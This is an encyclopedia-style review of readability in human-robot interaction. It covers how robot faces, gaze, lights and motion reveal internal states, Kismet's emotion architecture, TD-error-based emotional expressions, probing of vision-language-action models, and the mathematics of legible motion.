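# Readability in robots: how well expressions, gaze and other cues show what a robot is computing

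## What it means to read a robot

A robot is readable when people can tell from its outward behaviour what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Readability is a topic in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots work together or share a space. It matters most when someone is within reach of a robot that moves on its own. Engineers have tried to improve it with faces, eye movements, gestures, lights, sounds and the shape of the robot's motion. A cue is anything observable that people use to try to infer the robot's internal state. Internal state means any variable or process in the controller (the software that determines how the robot moves) that affects what the robot does, such as its current goal or its uncertainty about what the cameras have detected.

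Before a robot can move its arm, its controller has to compute a path, and it makes practical sense for the robot to stay still in the meantime. To a bystander, it then looks idle. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) report in *Expressing Thought* that even robotics researchers occasionally mistook a planning robot for an idle one, and that its darting arms or moving treads narrowly missed them when it suddenly started moving. The researchers knew that robots plan, but they could see no sign that the robot was doing so.

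The same problem has since appeared in public places. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. They discuss what researchers call the halting problem, in which a robot stops abruptly, people nearby stop too, and then nobody knows whether to go or wait. Self-driving cars do something similar when they appear to give way and then set off just as the other driver does. A halt is hard to interpret because the machine may be yielding, blocked, computing or finished. One remedy, suggested in *Invisible Strings* (2026), a set of design guidelines drawn from professional puppetry, is to keep one or two parts of a robot in constant slight motion, so that stillness stands out and can convey focus or a change of thought. The researchers knew of no earlier robot work that had used stillness on purpose to convey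 focus.

### From internal state to prediction

When someone reads a robot, they interpret a cue produced by its internal state and use that interpretation to predict what the robot will do. *A Survey of Nonverbal Signaling Methods for Non-Humanoid Robots* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes the first part of this process with the standard model of communication, in which the robot encodes information in a signal, the signal crosses a noisy channel, and a person decodes it. The person cannot observe the internal state directly and must infer it from cues, much as people do with each other. But people constantly give off cues without trying, through posture and gaze, while most robots do not, so somebody has to plan the robot's cues.

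Reading a robot can fail at the first step, when a cue does not follow the robot's internal state. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) asked people to teach a humanoid robot called Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons, by speaking and pointing, and then to have it switch them all on. The vision system sometimes missed a pointing gesture. In one version of the robot, the gaze moved to whichever button the system had registered, so a missed gesture was obvious at once. In the other version, Leonardo looked straight ahead during the teaching, which carried no information about its attention, but people still tried to read its gaze. They looked a bit confused when it did not follow their hand, often tried to look into the robot's eyes for a response, and discovered the failure only when they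 later asked for that button. The task took 101 seconds on average with the responsive version and 175 with the other. Each group had only nine people, and the difference cannot be attributed to gaze alone because the responsive robot also shrugged when it could not parse speech. The experiment still shows why it is useful to have a separate term, cue accuracy, for how closely a cue follows the internal state it appears to show.

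At the second link, a person may misread a cue that is correct. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) showed people a wheeled robot that announced its intentions either with a strip of LEDs or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which gestured, turned its head and spoke. They recruited 100 people for an online survey and 139 at a science museum in Munich. When a yellow light swept along the strip to signal a turn, like a car's indicator, 33% of answers were correct. When the humanoid looked left, pointed left and announced the turn aloud, 77% were correct. The figures for the strip and the humanoid were 39% and 85% for a request for attention, and 77% and 91% for an error. The average share of correct answers was 65% online and 35% in the museum.

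An experimenter triggered these cues by hand, so the controller could not have caused the mistakes. But the test could not show whether a cue reflects a robot's actual state, because Schreiter and colleagues measured only recognition, which is how often observers give a cue the meaning its designer intended. Observers can recognize a cue perfectly even if the robot displaying it has no such state. The study's signal for "idle" also left a still robot ambiguous. A steady green pulse covered both a robot between missions and a robot planning its next objective, so someone who read the light correctly would still not know whether the robot was about to set off.

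An observer's confidence does not show that they have read a robot correctly. In a 2011 experiment by Takayama and colleagues, animated signs of forethought made viewers surer of what a robot was trying to do, but their descriptions were not significantly more likely to be correct.

### Which states there are to show

Cha and colleagues group the states a robot might signal under condition, knowledge and activity. For someone trying to predict the next few seconds, a finer list is more useful: attention, goal, progress, the evaluation of events, and uncertainty. Attention shows whether the robot has registered an instruction or a person, as Leonardo's gaze did. Knowing the goal narrows down where a movement will end. Progress covers whether the robot is still planning, under way, stuck or done, which is the information missing in the case of the still robot. People who can see that a robot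 is uncertain know when to help. Leonardo gestured in confusion when it received a naming command without a pointing gesture, which gave the teacher a reason to point again.

The terms for a robot's evaluation of events come from human emotion. Belkaid's *Explanation through behavior* cites a proposal to compute joy and distress from the prediction errors in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Joy here means that an outcome was better than the system predicted, and distress means that it was worse. In Belkaid's earlier models, repeated failure led to a state labelled frustration, and long-lasting success led to one labelled boredom. These states are numbers in a learning algorithm, but they can be worth showing because they also change behaviour. In one of the models, they modulated visual attention, which directed the robot's gaze.

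Whether a robot can show any of these states depends on how its controller was made. In a hand-built controller, engineers design perception, planning and control as separate modules and give the planner a variable for the goal. A designer can make a lamp show the goal by connecting the lamp to that variable. A trained policy, which is a learned program that turns observations into actions, has no such labelled variable. In a vision-language-action model, now a common kind of trained policy, one neural network takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on an industrial arm, notes that this makes the decision process less transparent than in modular systems. Between input and output, the network has only hidden states, which are long lists of unlabelled numbers at its intermediate layers.

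Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. Their hand-built system, DIARC, stores facts in a form that a person can read, such as grasped(bowl_1) or should-move-towards(plate_1). The trained model, OpenVLA, has 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. The team recorded these hidden states during simulated pick-and-place tasks, wrote separate code to label what was true at each moment, and trained small linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict the labels from the numbers. Accuracy exceeded 0.90 at most layers. The hidden states therefore contained information about these facts, though the researchers had to supply the names for them. A bystander would most want this information when a robot is about to fail, but the study didn't test the probes in that situation, because its data came only from successful runs, five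 for each of ten tasks.

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used similar readouts in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* to recover information about states and actions from four such models, with an accuracy that varied by model, dataset and feature. A successful readout does not prove that the network uses that information, which has to be tested by changing the network's activity and seeing how its behavior changes. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* by activating groups of neurons associated with "fast" or "slow". In simulation, the arm moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" groups activated than with the "slow" ones.

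### Where cues come from

Breazeal and colleagues call communication explicit when it is deliberate, such as a nod in answer to a question. They call it implicit when behaviour happens to convey information, as when someone works out from a robot's gaze what has caught its attention. The distinction comes from human communication and fits robots a little awkwardly, because the team built Leonardo's implicit gaze and could switch it off for the experiment.

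Cues also differ in what causes them. A grounded cue is one the controller computes from an internal state that also helps decide what the robot does. An authored cue is one a designer writes, or a model generates, so that people will read it in a certain way, whether or not the matching state exists. Belkaid argues that a robot's social signals must be grounded to mean anything, and complains that in most experiments a person controls the signals remotely or scripts them in advance. One robot can use both kinds of cue. Leonardo's gaze towards a button resulted from the same processing that attached a name to the button, while its team said they included its blinks and idle movements to create "aliveness".

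A single cue can be partly grounded and partly authored. Takayama and colleagues suggested that a robot's control software could trigger an animated show of forethought whenever a task was coming up. The timing of such a cue would be grounded, but its form would be authored. Newer systems try to ground the form too. *Emo-H2A* (2026), for instance, drives a robot's face from the hidden states of a language model. However, Breazeal and colleagues warn that people have strong expectations about which cue goes with which mental state, and that a robot whose cues depart from the human pattern will lead them to wrong conclusions. Presumably this is true even when each cue accurately tracks something in the controller.

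### Readability and its rivals

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) surveyed research on interpretable agent behaviour because its terms overlapped and sometimes conflicted. The survey sorts the terms by whether the observer knows the robot's goal. If the goal is unknown, a plan is legible to the extent that it reduces the number of goals the robot might be pursuing. The survey treats the "transparency" of a plan as the same thing. If the goal is known, a plan is explicable when it is close to what the observer expected, and predictable when the part already carried out leaves few ways to finish.

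They illustrate the difference with a robot that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. If there are three possible destinations, a legible first move shows which one the robot is heading for, while a poor one is consistent with all three. In another case, the observer knows the destination but does not know that the robot's protruding arm might hit a wall on the straight route. The observer expects the robot to go straight, so its detour is inexplicable. But once the robot has started the detour, only one way to continue may remain, which makes the rest of the trip predictable. When several equally good routes lead to the goal, any of them would be explicable, but the observer cannot predict which one the robot will take.

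The problem with the detour is that the observer's model of the robot differs from the one its planner uses. An explanation about the arm could correct the observer's model without changing the path. According to the survey, a planner that can estimate what an observer will infer can also use the same methods to choose movements that hide the goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa, whose work on robot arms made "legibility" a technical term, define the terms slightly differently. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), legible motion lets an observer who has seen only part of a movement "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal", and predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. If two objects stand side by side, a hand that reaches straight for the one on the right is predictable, but early in the reach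 it could be heading for either. A hand that swings out to the right makes its goal clear sooner but looks odder. Their "predictable" is closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable than to what that group calls predictable. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) keeps the survey's division and uses predictability only for a person's ability to foresee how a partly observed behaviour will end.

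Other authors use such terms more loosely. Schreiter and colleagues call a light legible when people interpret its message correctly, and Breazeal and colleagues use "transparency" for making any internal state apparent. Readability is the broadest of the five terms. Legibility, explicability and predictability, as the planning literature defines them, cover goals and plans but not attention, uncertainty or the evaluation of events. They are also little help with a robot that is still planning, because it has not yet made a movement from which anyone could infer its goal.

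Researchers disagree about where to start in making a robot readable. Some would compute the cue from the robot's internal state, as Cynthia Breazeal did in the 1990s with the robot head Kismet, so that the cue reflects a state the robot is actually in. Others would choose the movement or expression from which observers will draw the right conclusion. A third group would give up the resemblance to people and use machine signals, such as lights, tones and text, whose meanings people can learn.

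## The case for computing the cue from the internal state

Some researchers hold that a robot's face is informative only if the process that moves it also controls the robot's behavior. Suppose a robot looks frightened and then turns away. If one variable in the controller caused both, the expression will still precede the turn in situations nobody planned for, whereas an expression scripted separately will match the turn only in situations the designer foresaw.

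Breazeal built Kismet to compute its expressions from its internal state. Breazeal's doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (2000), made "readable social cues" a design requirement, so that people would get feedback on the robot's internal state and adjust how they treat it. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes the emotion system that moved Kismet's face, and calls the face "a window into its underlying affective assessment". Breazeal uses "fear" and "joy" to name computational processes in the robot's controller. Whether those are the right words affects how well people can predict the robot.

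### How Kismet's controller arrived at an emotion

Kismet was about one and a half times the size of an adult's head. It could move its facial features, including its eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears, in 15 independent ways, and its eyes and neck in six more. It had no arms or wheels, so it could only do things such as search for a face, lean towards a toy, babble, or close its eyes and turn away.

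The robot's slowest-changing internal states were three drives: a social drive to be with people, a stimulation drive to play with toys, and a fatigue drive to rest. Each was a number with an acceptable middle range, which Breazeal calls the homeostatic regime. Without the right stimulus, the social and stimulation drives rose into an under-stimulated regime. If the stimulus was too strong, for example because a person came too close to the robot's eyes, these two drives fell into an overwhelmed regime. The fatigue drive built up while the robot was awake. When the robot "slept", all three drives returned to the middle range.

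Processes called releasers, which Breazeal wrote by hand, then combined these drives with what the cameras and microphones detected. If the stimulation drive was active and a toy appeared at a comfortable distance and speed, the releaser for a desired toy switched on. If the social drive was active, the same toy switched on the releaser for an undesired toy. A toy that came too close and moved too fast switched on the releaser for a threatening toy. The controller counted the absence of a face as a loss if the robot was looking for people, and as a success if it was escaping from someone. Because the robot's reactions depend on its drives and current behaviour, someone who holds up a harmless toy and sees a look of disgust can infer that the robot is not after toys at the moment.

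The controller tagged each active releaser with three numbers between −1250 and +1250. Arousal represented how stimulating the event was, valence how favourable it was, and stance whether the robot should approach or retreat. Because the tags shared a scale, the controller could combine things as different as a lack of company and a scolding voice.

Breazeal chose the tags, giving high arousal to things that were close, fast or large, and positive valence and an approaching stance to things that served the current goal. Praise got positive valence, while scolding got negative valence and low arousal. A drive in its middle range added positive valence. An under-stimulated drive added negative valence and low arousal, which produced boredom and eventually sorrow, and an overwhelmed drive added negative valence and high arousal, which produced distress. A behaviour that reached its goal also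 added positive valence, while one that kept failing added negative valence and a stance that shifted gradually from withdrawal towards approach, so prolonged failure ended in anger. Kismet's face could therefore reflect progress towards a goal as well as the evaluation of events.

Nine emotions competed for control: joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow, surprise, interest, boredom and calm. Each had its own region in the space of arousal, valence and stance. For each emotion, a filter averaged only the tags compatible with its region. The deeper the average lay inside the region, the more support the emotion received. Fear needed high arousal, negative valence and a withdrawing stance, and got no support if one was missing. An earlier version had averaged all the tags. When Kismet was tired and someone threatened it with a toy, the low arousal from fatigue cancelled the high arousal from the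 threat, and the robot failed to protect itself.

The controller then computed the activation of each emotion:

A = E + B + P − D

E is the support from current events. B is a constant that makes some emotions easier to set off than others. P is a bonus for the emotion that is already active, which stops the robot from flickering between two states. D is a decay term that returns an active emotion to its baseline within seconds. As an invented example, suppose anger is active with E = 500, B = 50 and P = 150, and a threat gives fear E = 600 and B = 50. Anger totals 700 and fear 650, so anger stays active at first. Once D has grown to 100, anger drops to 600, below fear's 650, and fear becomes the active emotion.

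Only the emotion with the highest activation took effect. It sent activation to a matching behaviour, such as escape for fear, and sent its arousal, valence and stance to the motors of the face, voice and body. The robot's expression and behaviour therefore had the same cause, as the theory requires.

### How the emotion became a face

Breazeal composed Kismet's expressions from nine basis postures, each of which specified positions for the facial features. Six of them lay at the ends of the three scales. High arousal looked surprised and low arousal looked tired. Positive valence looked content and negative valence unhappy, while an open stance looked accepting and a closed one stern. Anger, fear and disgust each had a special posture too, with distinctive features such as the snarl of an angry mouth. The face was the sum of three blends:

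arousal part = a × High + (1 − a) × Low

valence part = b × Positive + (1 − b) × Negative

stance part = F + (1 − d) × [g × Open + (1 − g) × Closed]

The weights a, b and g run from 0 to 1 and vary with arousal, valence and stance. F is the contribution of the special postures and d is their combined weight. Each special posture has full weight at one point in the space. Its weight falls off linearly over a short distance from that point, so no two special postures overlap.

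In Breazeal's own example, a threatening toy has the tags 1200 for arousal, −1000 for valence and −1000 for stance. Assume that it is the only active input and that each weight rises in a straight line from 0 at −1250 to 1 at +1250. Then:

a = (1200 + 1250) / 2500 = 0.98

b = g = (−1000 + 1250) / 2500 = 0.10

Before the special fear posture is added, Kismet's face is thus 98% of the way from tired to surprised, with weights of only 0.10 on the content posture and 0.10 on the accepting (open) one. Its eyes widen and its ears go up, while the negative valence pulls its lips down and furrows its brows. If the fear posture, a terrified grimace, is then added to the stance part with a weight of, say, 0.6, the weights on the open and closed postures shrink to 0.04 and 0.36.

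Breazeal added the stance scale to James Russell's psychological model, which arranges facial expressions by arousal and pleasure alone. In Russell's model, anger and fear lie close together because both are intense and unpleasant. But an angry animal typically attacks and a frightened one flees, so anyone who confuses the two emotions will expect the opposite behavior. Adding stance as a third scale places them far apart, so the robot is less likely to activate one when it should activate the other.

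Kismet's face changed continuously because the three numbers did. If someone waved a toy closer and closer, Kismet looked increasingly distressed before it looked afraid, and if the person spoke soothingly, its expression gradually became more subdued. People could see both the robot's current state and the direction in which it was changing.

### Why the face changed before the robot acted

Each of Kismet's emotions had to pass one threshold before it showed on the face and a higher one before it triggered a behaviour. As fear rose, Kismet first looked frightened, and closed its eyes and turned its head away only if the fear kept rising. If the thresholds had been equal, the expression would have appeared with the escape, too late to serve as a warning. Because the expression came first, a person who had shaken a toy too close to the robot saw the effect at once, could work out the cause,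 and knew what the robot was likely to do next.

The delay also gave the person time to prevent the escape. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) writes that Kismet's emotional responses were meant both to reflect how well the robot was meeting its drives and goals and to regulate how people treated it. A frightened look that makes someone lower the toy has served both purposes, even though the escape never happens. The accuracy of such a face should therefore be judged by whether the escape follows when the person ignores the expression and keeps shaking the toy, not by how often it follows overall.

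### Emotions from a learning signal

Kismet did not yet learn from its exchanges with people. A robot that learns by reinforcement is also harder to read because it has to try some actions that it does not currently rate as the best. An observer who sees it do something that looks pointless cannot tell whether it is exploring and needs no help, or acting on a bad estimate that somebody should correct.

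Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose to make this visible with emotional expressions computed from the learning algorithm itself. They set aside emotion models based on drives or on fixed links between events and emotions, both of which Kismet used, because such models need assumptions from outside the algorithm. Their raw material is the temporal-difference error, the quantity from which many reinforcement learners learn. The algorithm keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each action, it compares that estimate with what it has just found out:

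TD = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, and γ discounts future rewards. The algorithm adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate, so it rates the action higher or lower next time. Joy is then defined as a positive error and distress as a negative one, and the size of the error sets the intensity.

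For example, a robot learning to fetch a drink might value the action "go to the kitchen" at 2.0 when it is in the hallway. It goes to the kitchen, receives no reward yet, and finds that its best next action is worth 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3.0 − 2.0 = +0.7, so the robot shows joy. If it adds half the error to its estimate, the estimate rises to 2.35. The same trip then produces an error of 0.35 the next time and about 0.18 the time after that, so the joy it shows fades as it learns. If the kitchen door had been locked on the first trip and the best available action had been worth only 1.0, the error would have been 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.1, and the robot would have shown distress.

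A robot can compute hope and fear by applying the same arithmetic to simulated steps, but it needs a model of its surroundings to predict what an action would lead to. If the model predicts the locked door while the robot is still in the hallway, the simulated error is −1.1 and the robot shows fear before it has moved. Broekens and Chetouani describe a small simulation in which an agent walked along a slippery slope beside a cliff. Its fear grew as it neared the edge and when it simulated more possible futures.

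The definitions come from a general theory of emotion. In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) argues that all emotions, including those of people and other animals, are manifestations of temporal-difference errors. In one example, a six-year-old at a ravine is unafraid, while the mother, who is holding on to the child, imagines the fall and feels fear. The proposal for robots does not depend on the theory being right about people, because a robot has a temporal-difference error either way, and that error changes what the robot will do.

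Broekens and Chetouani describe how this might work with an imaginary new household robot. The robot wanders around a bedroom, and its owner, who thinks it is lost, leads it back to the living room. If the robot had emotional expressions, the owner would see joy while it explored, then distress and fear when it was led away, and would let it carry on. The robot shows joy in the bedroom because its reward at that moment is the reduction of uncertainty, which the owner cannot see. Another robot might wander around the same room with the same smile because of a badly chosen reward. The expression is accurate in both cases, but the owner has to know what the robot is rewarded for to interpret it.

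A temporal-difference error also measures change relative to expectation, not how well things are going overall. A robot that has learned to expect a poor result and gets one has an error of zero, as does a robot that has learned to expect a good result and gets one. Similarly, Broekens points out that imagining a future situation no longer produces fear once the robot's estimates fully include that situation's value. The face would therefore be most informative during learning. Once the robot is trained, a neutral expression could mean either that it reliably succeeds or that it reliably fails.

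### What happened when people taught such a robot

Researchers have used the temporal-difference error to control more than a robot's face. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020), a robot tried to learn the right sequence of balls from people's joystick feedback. The error determined its expression, its gaze and how certain its movements looked in one session, while in another the robot only pointed at the balls. In *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot’s Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction*, 28 people online rated emotional behaviours intended to make a robot's learning process clearer.

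Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023), in *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the result of that online study inconclusive and mention a later one that found a slight increase in transparency. In their own experiment, 61 adults taught the small humanoid robot NAO the meaning of three colours. The robot asked which colour its eyes should turn, tried one, and asked whether it was right. With 20 participants, it showed no emotion. With another 20, it expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and short phrases whenever the actual or simulated error rose above 0.2 or fell below −0.2. With the remaining 21, it did the same and also named the colour it hoped for or feared.

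The expressions made almost no difference. The robot learned equally fast in all three groups, and people chose colours in much the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people rated the robot with emotions as more novel than the robot without them (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale). Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens attribute this to the task. It was so simple that the teachers could follow the robot's progress without its expressions, and because they chose every colour themselves, they never had to decide whether to intervene. The emotions also gave them no reason to teach differently, since a teacher would still have to teach the robot red even if it showed fear of being asked for red.

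This explanation is plausible, though the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. They measured how the teaching went and how people rated the robot, but did not ask anyone what the robot was computing or would do next, and they do not stress this limitation. The result is therefore evidence against the practical value of these expressions in an easy task, but it does not show whether people understood them.

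The colour task also shows a problem that Broekens and Chetouani had anticipated. They note that a robot can compute and express an emotion without letting it influence anything else, and that people who see a frightened robot will probably expect it to respond to the danger. In the task, fear came just before the robot asked its usual question, which it asked whether or not it was afraid. The values behind the fear did affect the robot's choices, but the fear itself led to nothing that a teacher could observe. Kismet's fear, by contrast, sent activation to an escape behaviour.

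### Belkaid's framework

In 2023, Belkaid turned the idea into a general framework called explanation through behaviour. It starts from the problem that deep neural networks are hard to explain. A robot that described each of its processing steps aloud would overwhelm its user with useless information. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long faced a similar problem with the brain, which they study by inferring hidden processes from behaviour. Robots, unlike most AI systems, have bodies that people can watch. Belkaid therefore proposes a design principle for engineers, that a robot's ordinary behaviour should give observers insight into its internal processes.

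In this framework, emotion-like states link a robot's internal processes to its visible signals. In animals, emotion regulates how an individual responds to threats and opportunities, and its expression informs others. A robot could likewise use a variable such as frustration both to regulate its behavior and to inform observers. In Belkaid's earlier models, for example, frustration redirected the robot's gaze without anyone having to script the shift.

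The comparison with neuroscience is weaker than it looks, because scientists who infer mental processes from behaviour repeat their experiments many times under varied conditions, whereas a passer-by may see one robot do one thing once. The passer-by can learn more from that glance if the robot expresses a single emotional variable, which condenses much of its history. But the variable also discards most of the detail, so an observer who sees frustration can tell that the robot keeps failing, but not at which part of the task. Belkaid acknowledges that people have misread robots' signals in earlier studies, and treats evaluation with human observers as a separate challenge from building robots whose signals are grounded.

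### Accurate about a number, not about a feeling

One objection to all these systems is that a designer supplied the emotions. Breazeal chose Kismet's tags and named its states, so its face accurately showed a control variable, not a feeling. The researchers accept this point. In her thesis, Breazeal claims no equivalence between Kismet's processes and human emotions. Broekens writes that learning machines only simulate emotions, just as a weather simulation only simulates rain, and that readers should not take labels such as joy and fear literally.

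For someone who wants to predict a robot, the concession matters little as long as the word creates the right expectation. "Fear" is a good name for the state that made Kismet turn away, because people expect a frightened creature to withdraw. The tags were arbitrary in one sense, but the same tags affected both the face and the behaviour. If Breazeal had given the threatening toy a positive valence and an approaching stance, Kismet would have looked pleased or interested and would not have fled.

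The basis postures had no such protection. Someone could have swapped the content and unhappy postures without changing anything else the robot did, and people would have misread it. So even Kismet's face was partly an authored cue, which is why Breazeal had to test whether people recognized its expressions.

Emotion words cause trouble when they suggest more than the variable does. In one study, five women praised, scolded, soothed and called to Kismet, and several of them felt "terrible" or "guilty" when scolding made it look sad. A person who has made a child look sorry expects the child to remember the scolding. In listing what each emotion was for, Breazeal wrote that sorrow would "eventually" discourage the behaviour that had led to the scolding, but Kismet's emotions decayed within seconds and the robot learned nothing from them. Anyone who relied on the sad face to predict that Kismet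 would not repeat the behaviour would have been wrong, even though the face accurately displayed the sorrow variable.

Distress computed from a temporal-difference error does better here because it occurs when the algorithm lowers its estimate of an action's value, which makes the robot less likely to repeat what it just did. Broekens and Chetouani still wonder whether continued distress would be clearer as frustration, and whether joy is the best way to show that learning is going well. Researchers can compute the size and sign of the error, but only experiments with people can show which expression leads observers to interpret it correctly.

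### How much of the decision reached the face

A more serious objection in Kismet's case is that its emotions did not determine most of its decisions. Breazeal contrasts it with Cathexis, an earlier architecture by Juan Velásquez in which the emotion system dominated the choice of behaviour. In Kismet, a separate behaviour system played the dominant role. It weighed what the robot perceived against several internal factors, only one of which was emotion, and the winning behaviour set the robot's current goal. When conditions became bad enough, the emotion system could take control until they improved.

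Some of the behaviour system's activity showed on Kismet's face, because success and prolonged failure had their own tags, but much of it did not. When an interaction was going well, Kismet spent most of its time in a few states, such as contentment and interest, and it could play in many different ways without its emotional state changing. The competition between emotions removed more information, because the face showed only the winning emotion, even when another had almost matched it.

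Breazeal could have made the face more informative by giving the emotion system more control, as in Cathexis. She deliberately limited that control so that Kismet could play in many different ways without needing a different emotion for each. This made the robot harder to predict from its expression. The face was a good guide when Kismet was about to protest or withdraw, but those moments were a minority. During ordinary play, it showed that things were going well, and people had to look elsewhere, for instance at the robot's eyes, to work out what it would do next.

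## The case for designing the cue around the observer

Breazeal could compute Kismet's fear, but still had to find out which face people would read as fearful. Other researchers start with how people read the robot, because a robot is readable only if somebody draws the right conclusion from what it does. They first study what people infer from a movement or a sound, then build the cue that leads to the inference they want.

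This view is persuasive largely because people interpret moving things whether or not anyone intended them to. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (Schulz, Torresen and Herstad, 2019) recalls a classic experiment in which most viewers of a film of moving shapes described a story and gave the shapes personalities. According to *Invisible Strings*, an audience will always assume that a puppet has emotions, even when the puppet is still. So a robot arm that takes the shortest path to a cup is already giving bystanders a cue, and they will draw conclusions from it. If its engineers ignore bystanders, nobody will have checked whether those conclusions are right.

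This approach also requires little of the robot. Kismet needed drives, tags and competing emotions before its face could move. A designer who starts from the observer mainly needs to know what the robot is about to do, and can work with a robot arm that has no face. The designer can even test a cue on an animated film of the robot before anyone programs the real one.

### Anticipation and reaction

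Disney animators developed twelve principles for making a drawn character's actions clear, and taught them to newcomers. One is anticipation, in which a character visibly prepares for a major action, for instance by reaching back before a throw, so that the audience knows what is coming. In 1987, John Lasseter of Pixar gave the example of a character who wants to snatch cheese from a mousetrap. Its eyes go to the cheese well before its hand does, because this is a big decision and the character needs time to think. When something surprises a character, the body should move first. The order of gaze and movement therefore shows whether the character planned the action.

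A robot's reaction after an action shows whether the action had the intended result. If a robot lets go of a door handle and the door is still shut, it may have failed to open the door, or it may only have been checking the lock. If it then slumps, people can tell that it was trying to open the door.

Schulz and colleagues point out that nobody had verified the twelve principles of animation scientifically, despite their long record in successful films. They reviewed 27 papers in which people evaluated robots that moved using animation techniques, and concluded that these techniques help people understand what a robot intends to do and what state it is in. The review included pilot and informal studies, so it supports the general approach better than it supports any one principle.

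### Surer but not more accurate

In a 2011 experiment, Takayama and colleagues tested forethought and reaction separately. Dooley, a character animator at Pixar, animated a model of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a person into a room, and asking someone to plug it in. In the version with forethought, the robot looked in the direction it was about to turn, and before opening the door it looked around the handle and scratched its head. Small movements towards a person or object showed engagement, and a slight rise of the torso showed confidence. In the version without forethought, the robot made only the movements the task required. To show a reaction, the robot rolled away at a lively pace after a success and slumped off slowly after a failure.

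The team showed the clips online to 273 adults in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Four groups of viewers saw robots that differed in whether they showed forethought and whether they reacted to the outcome. Everyone saw all four tasks, and the robot succeeded at two and failed at two.

The first four clips stopped before the robot acted. Viewers described in their own words what it was trying to do and rated how sure they were from 1 to 7. The team counted a description as correct if it contained either of two verbs, which for the door were "open" and "enter".

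Viewers' average sureness rose from 5.20 without forethought to 5.69 with it (p < .0001), but forethought did not significantly increase the share of correct descriptions (p = .37). The task mattered far more, with viewers correct 84% of the time for the door, 78% for the plug, 64% for the drink and 29% for the ushering.

Takayama and colleagues suspect that the scenes made the answers too easy to guess. The door clip contained only a robot, a person and a door, so viewers hardly needed to see the robot scratch its head to guess what would happen. The scoring was also crude, because only "direct" and "greet" counted as correct for the ushering task. Someone who wrote that the robot was showing a visitor in would have been marked wrong. The low figure for ushering may therefore partly reflect people's choice of words, and such scoring noise could hide a small real benefit of forethought.

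Even so, the experiment shows that a cue can make people surer without a detectable gain in accuracy. A designer who measured only confidence would have judged the forethought a success. Misplaced confidence matters for safety because a visitor who is wrongly sure what a robot will do may step into its path, while one who is unsure can keep their distance.

The other ratings raise a similar worry. Viewers found the robot more appealing when it showed forethought (4.83 against 4.27 on a seven-point scale) and more approachable (5.05 against 4.54). Looking happy or disappointed at the outcome raised its rating for competence and intelligence from 3.86 to 4.72, about as much as succeeding at the task did (3.86 to 4.74). A disappointed slump is useful because it shows people that the task has failed, but it also made viewers think the robot was more capable, though it does not improve the robot's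 abilities.

### The mathematics of legible motion

Animators rely on trained judgement to decide how much to exaggerate. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) instead presents a mathematical model of the observer. A robot can use this model to calculate how legible a possible movement is, meaning how early and how surely the movement reveals the robot's goal.

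The model rests on a finding from psychology, that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost C measures how inefficient a path is, for example by its length. The observer considers expensive paths possible but unlikely, with a probability proportional to exp(−C). To judge a goal G, the observer compares all the paths to G that begin with the movement seen so far with all the paths to G from the start. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each of these sets by its cheapest path. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the goal:

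P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

S is the starting point and Q is where the hand is now. C(S to Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V(Q, G) and V(S, G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal G from Q and from S. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less probable when the observed path would be a detour on the way to it.

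Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (10, 2) and another at (10, −2). The observer considers both equally likely, and cost is path length. The hand is going for the upper cup. Halfway along the straight path, at (5, 1), it is √(5² + 1²) = 5.10 from the upper cup and √(5² + 3²) = 5.83 from the lower one. The other terms are the same for both cups and cancel, so:

P(upper cup) = exp(−5.10) / [exp(−5.10) + exp(−5.83)] = 0.68

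If the hand instead bows upwards and passes through (5, 3), it is still 5.10 from the upper cup but 7.07 from the lower one. The probability that it is heading for the upper cup rises to 0.88, so the observer is much surer at the halfway point. If the bowed path consists of two straight pieces, its length is 10.93, only 7% more than the direct path's 10.20.

To compare whole movements, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal, G*, over the duration T of the movement and give more weight to the early part:

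legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

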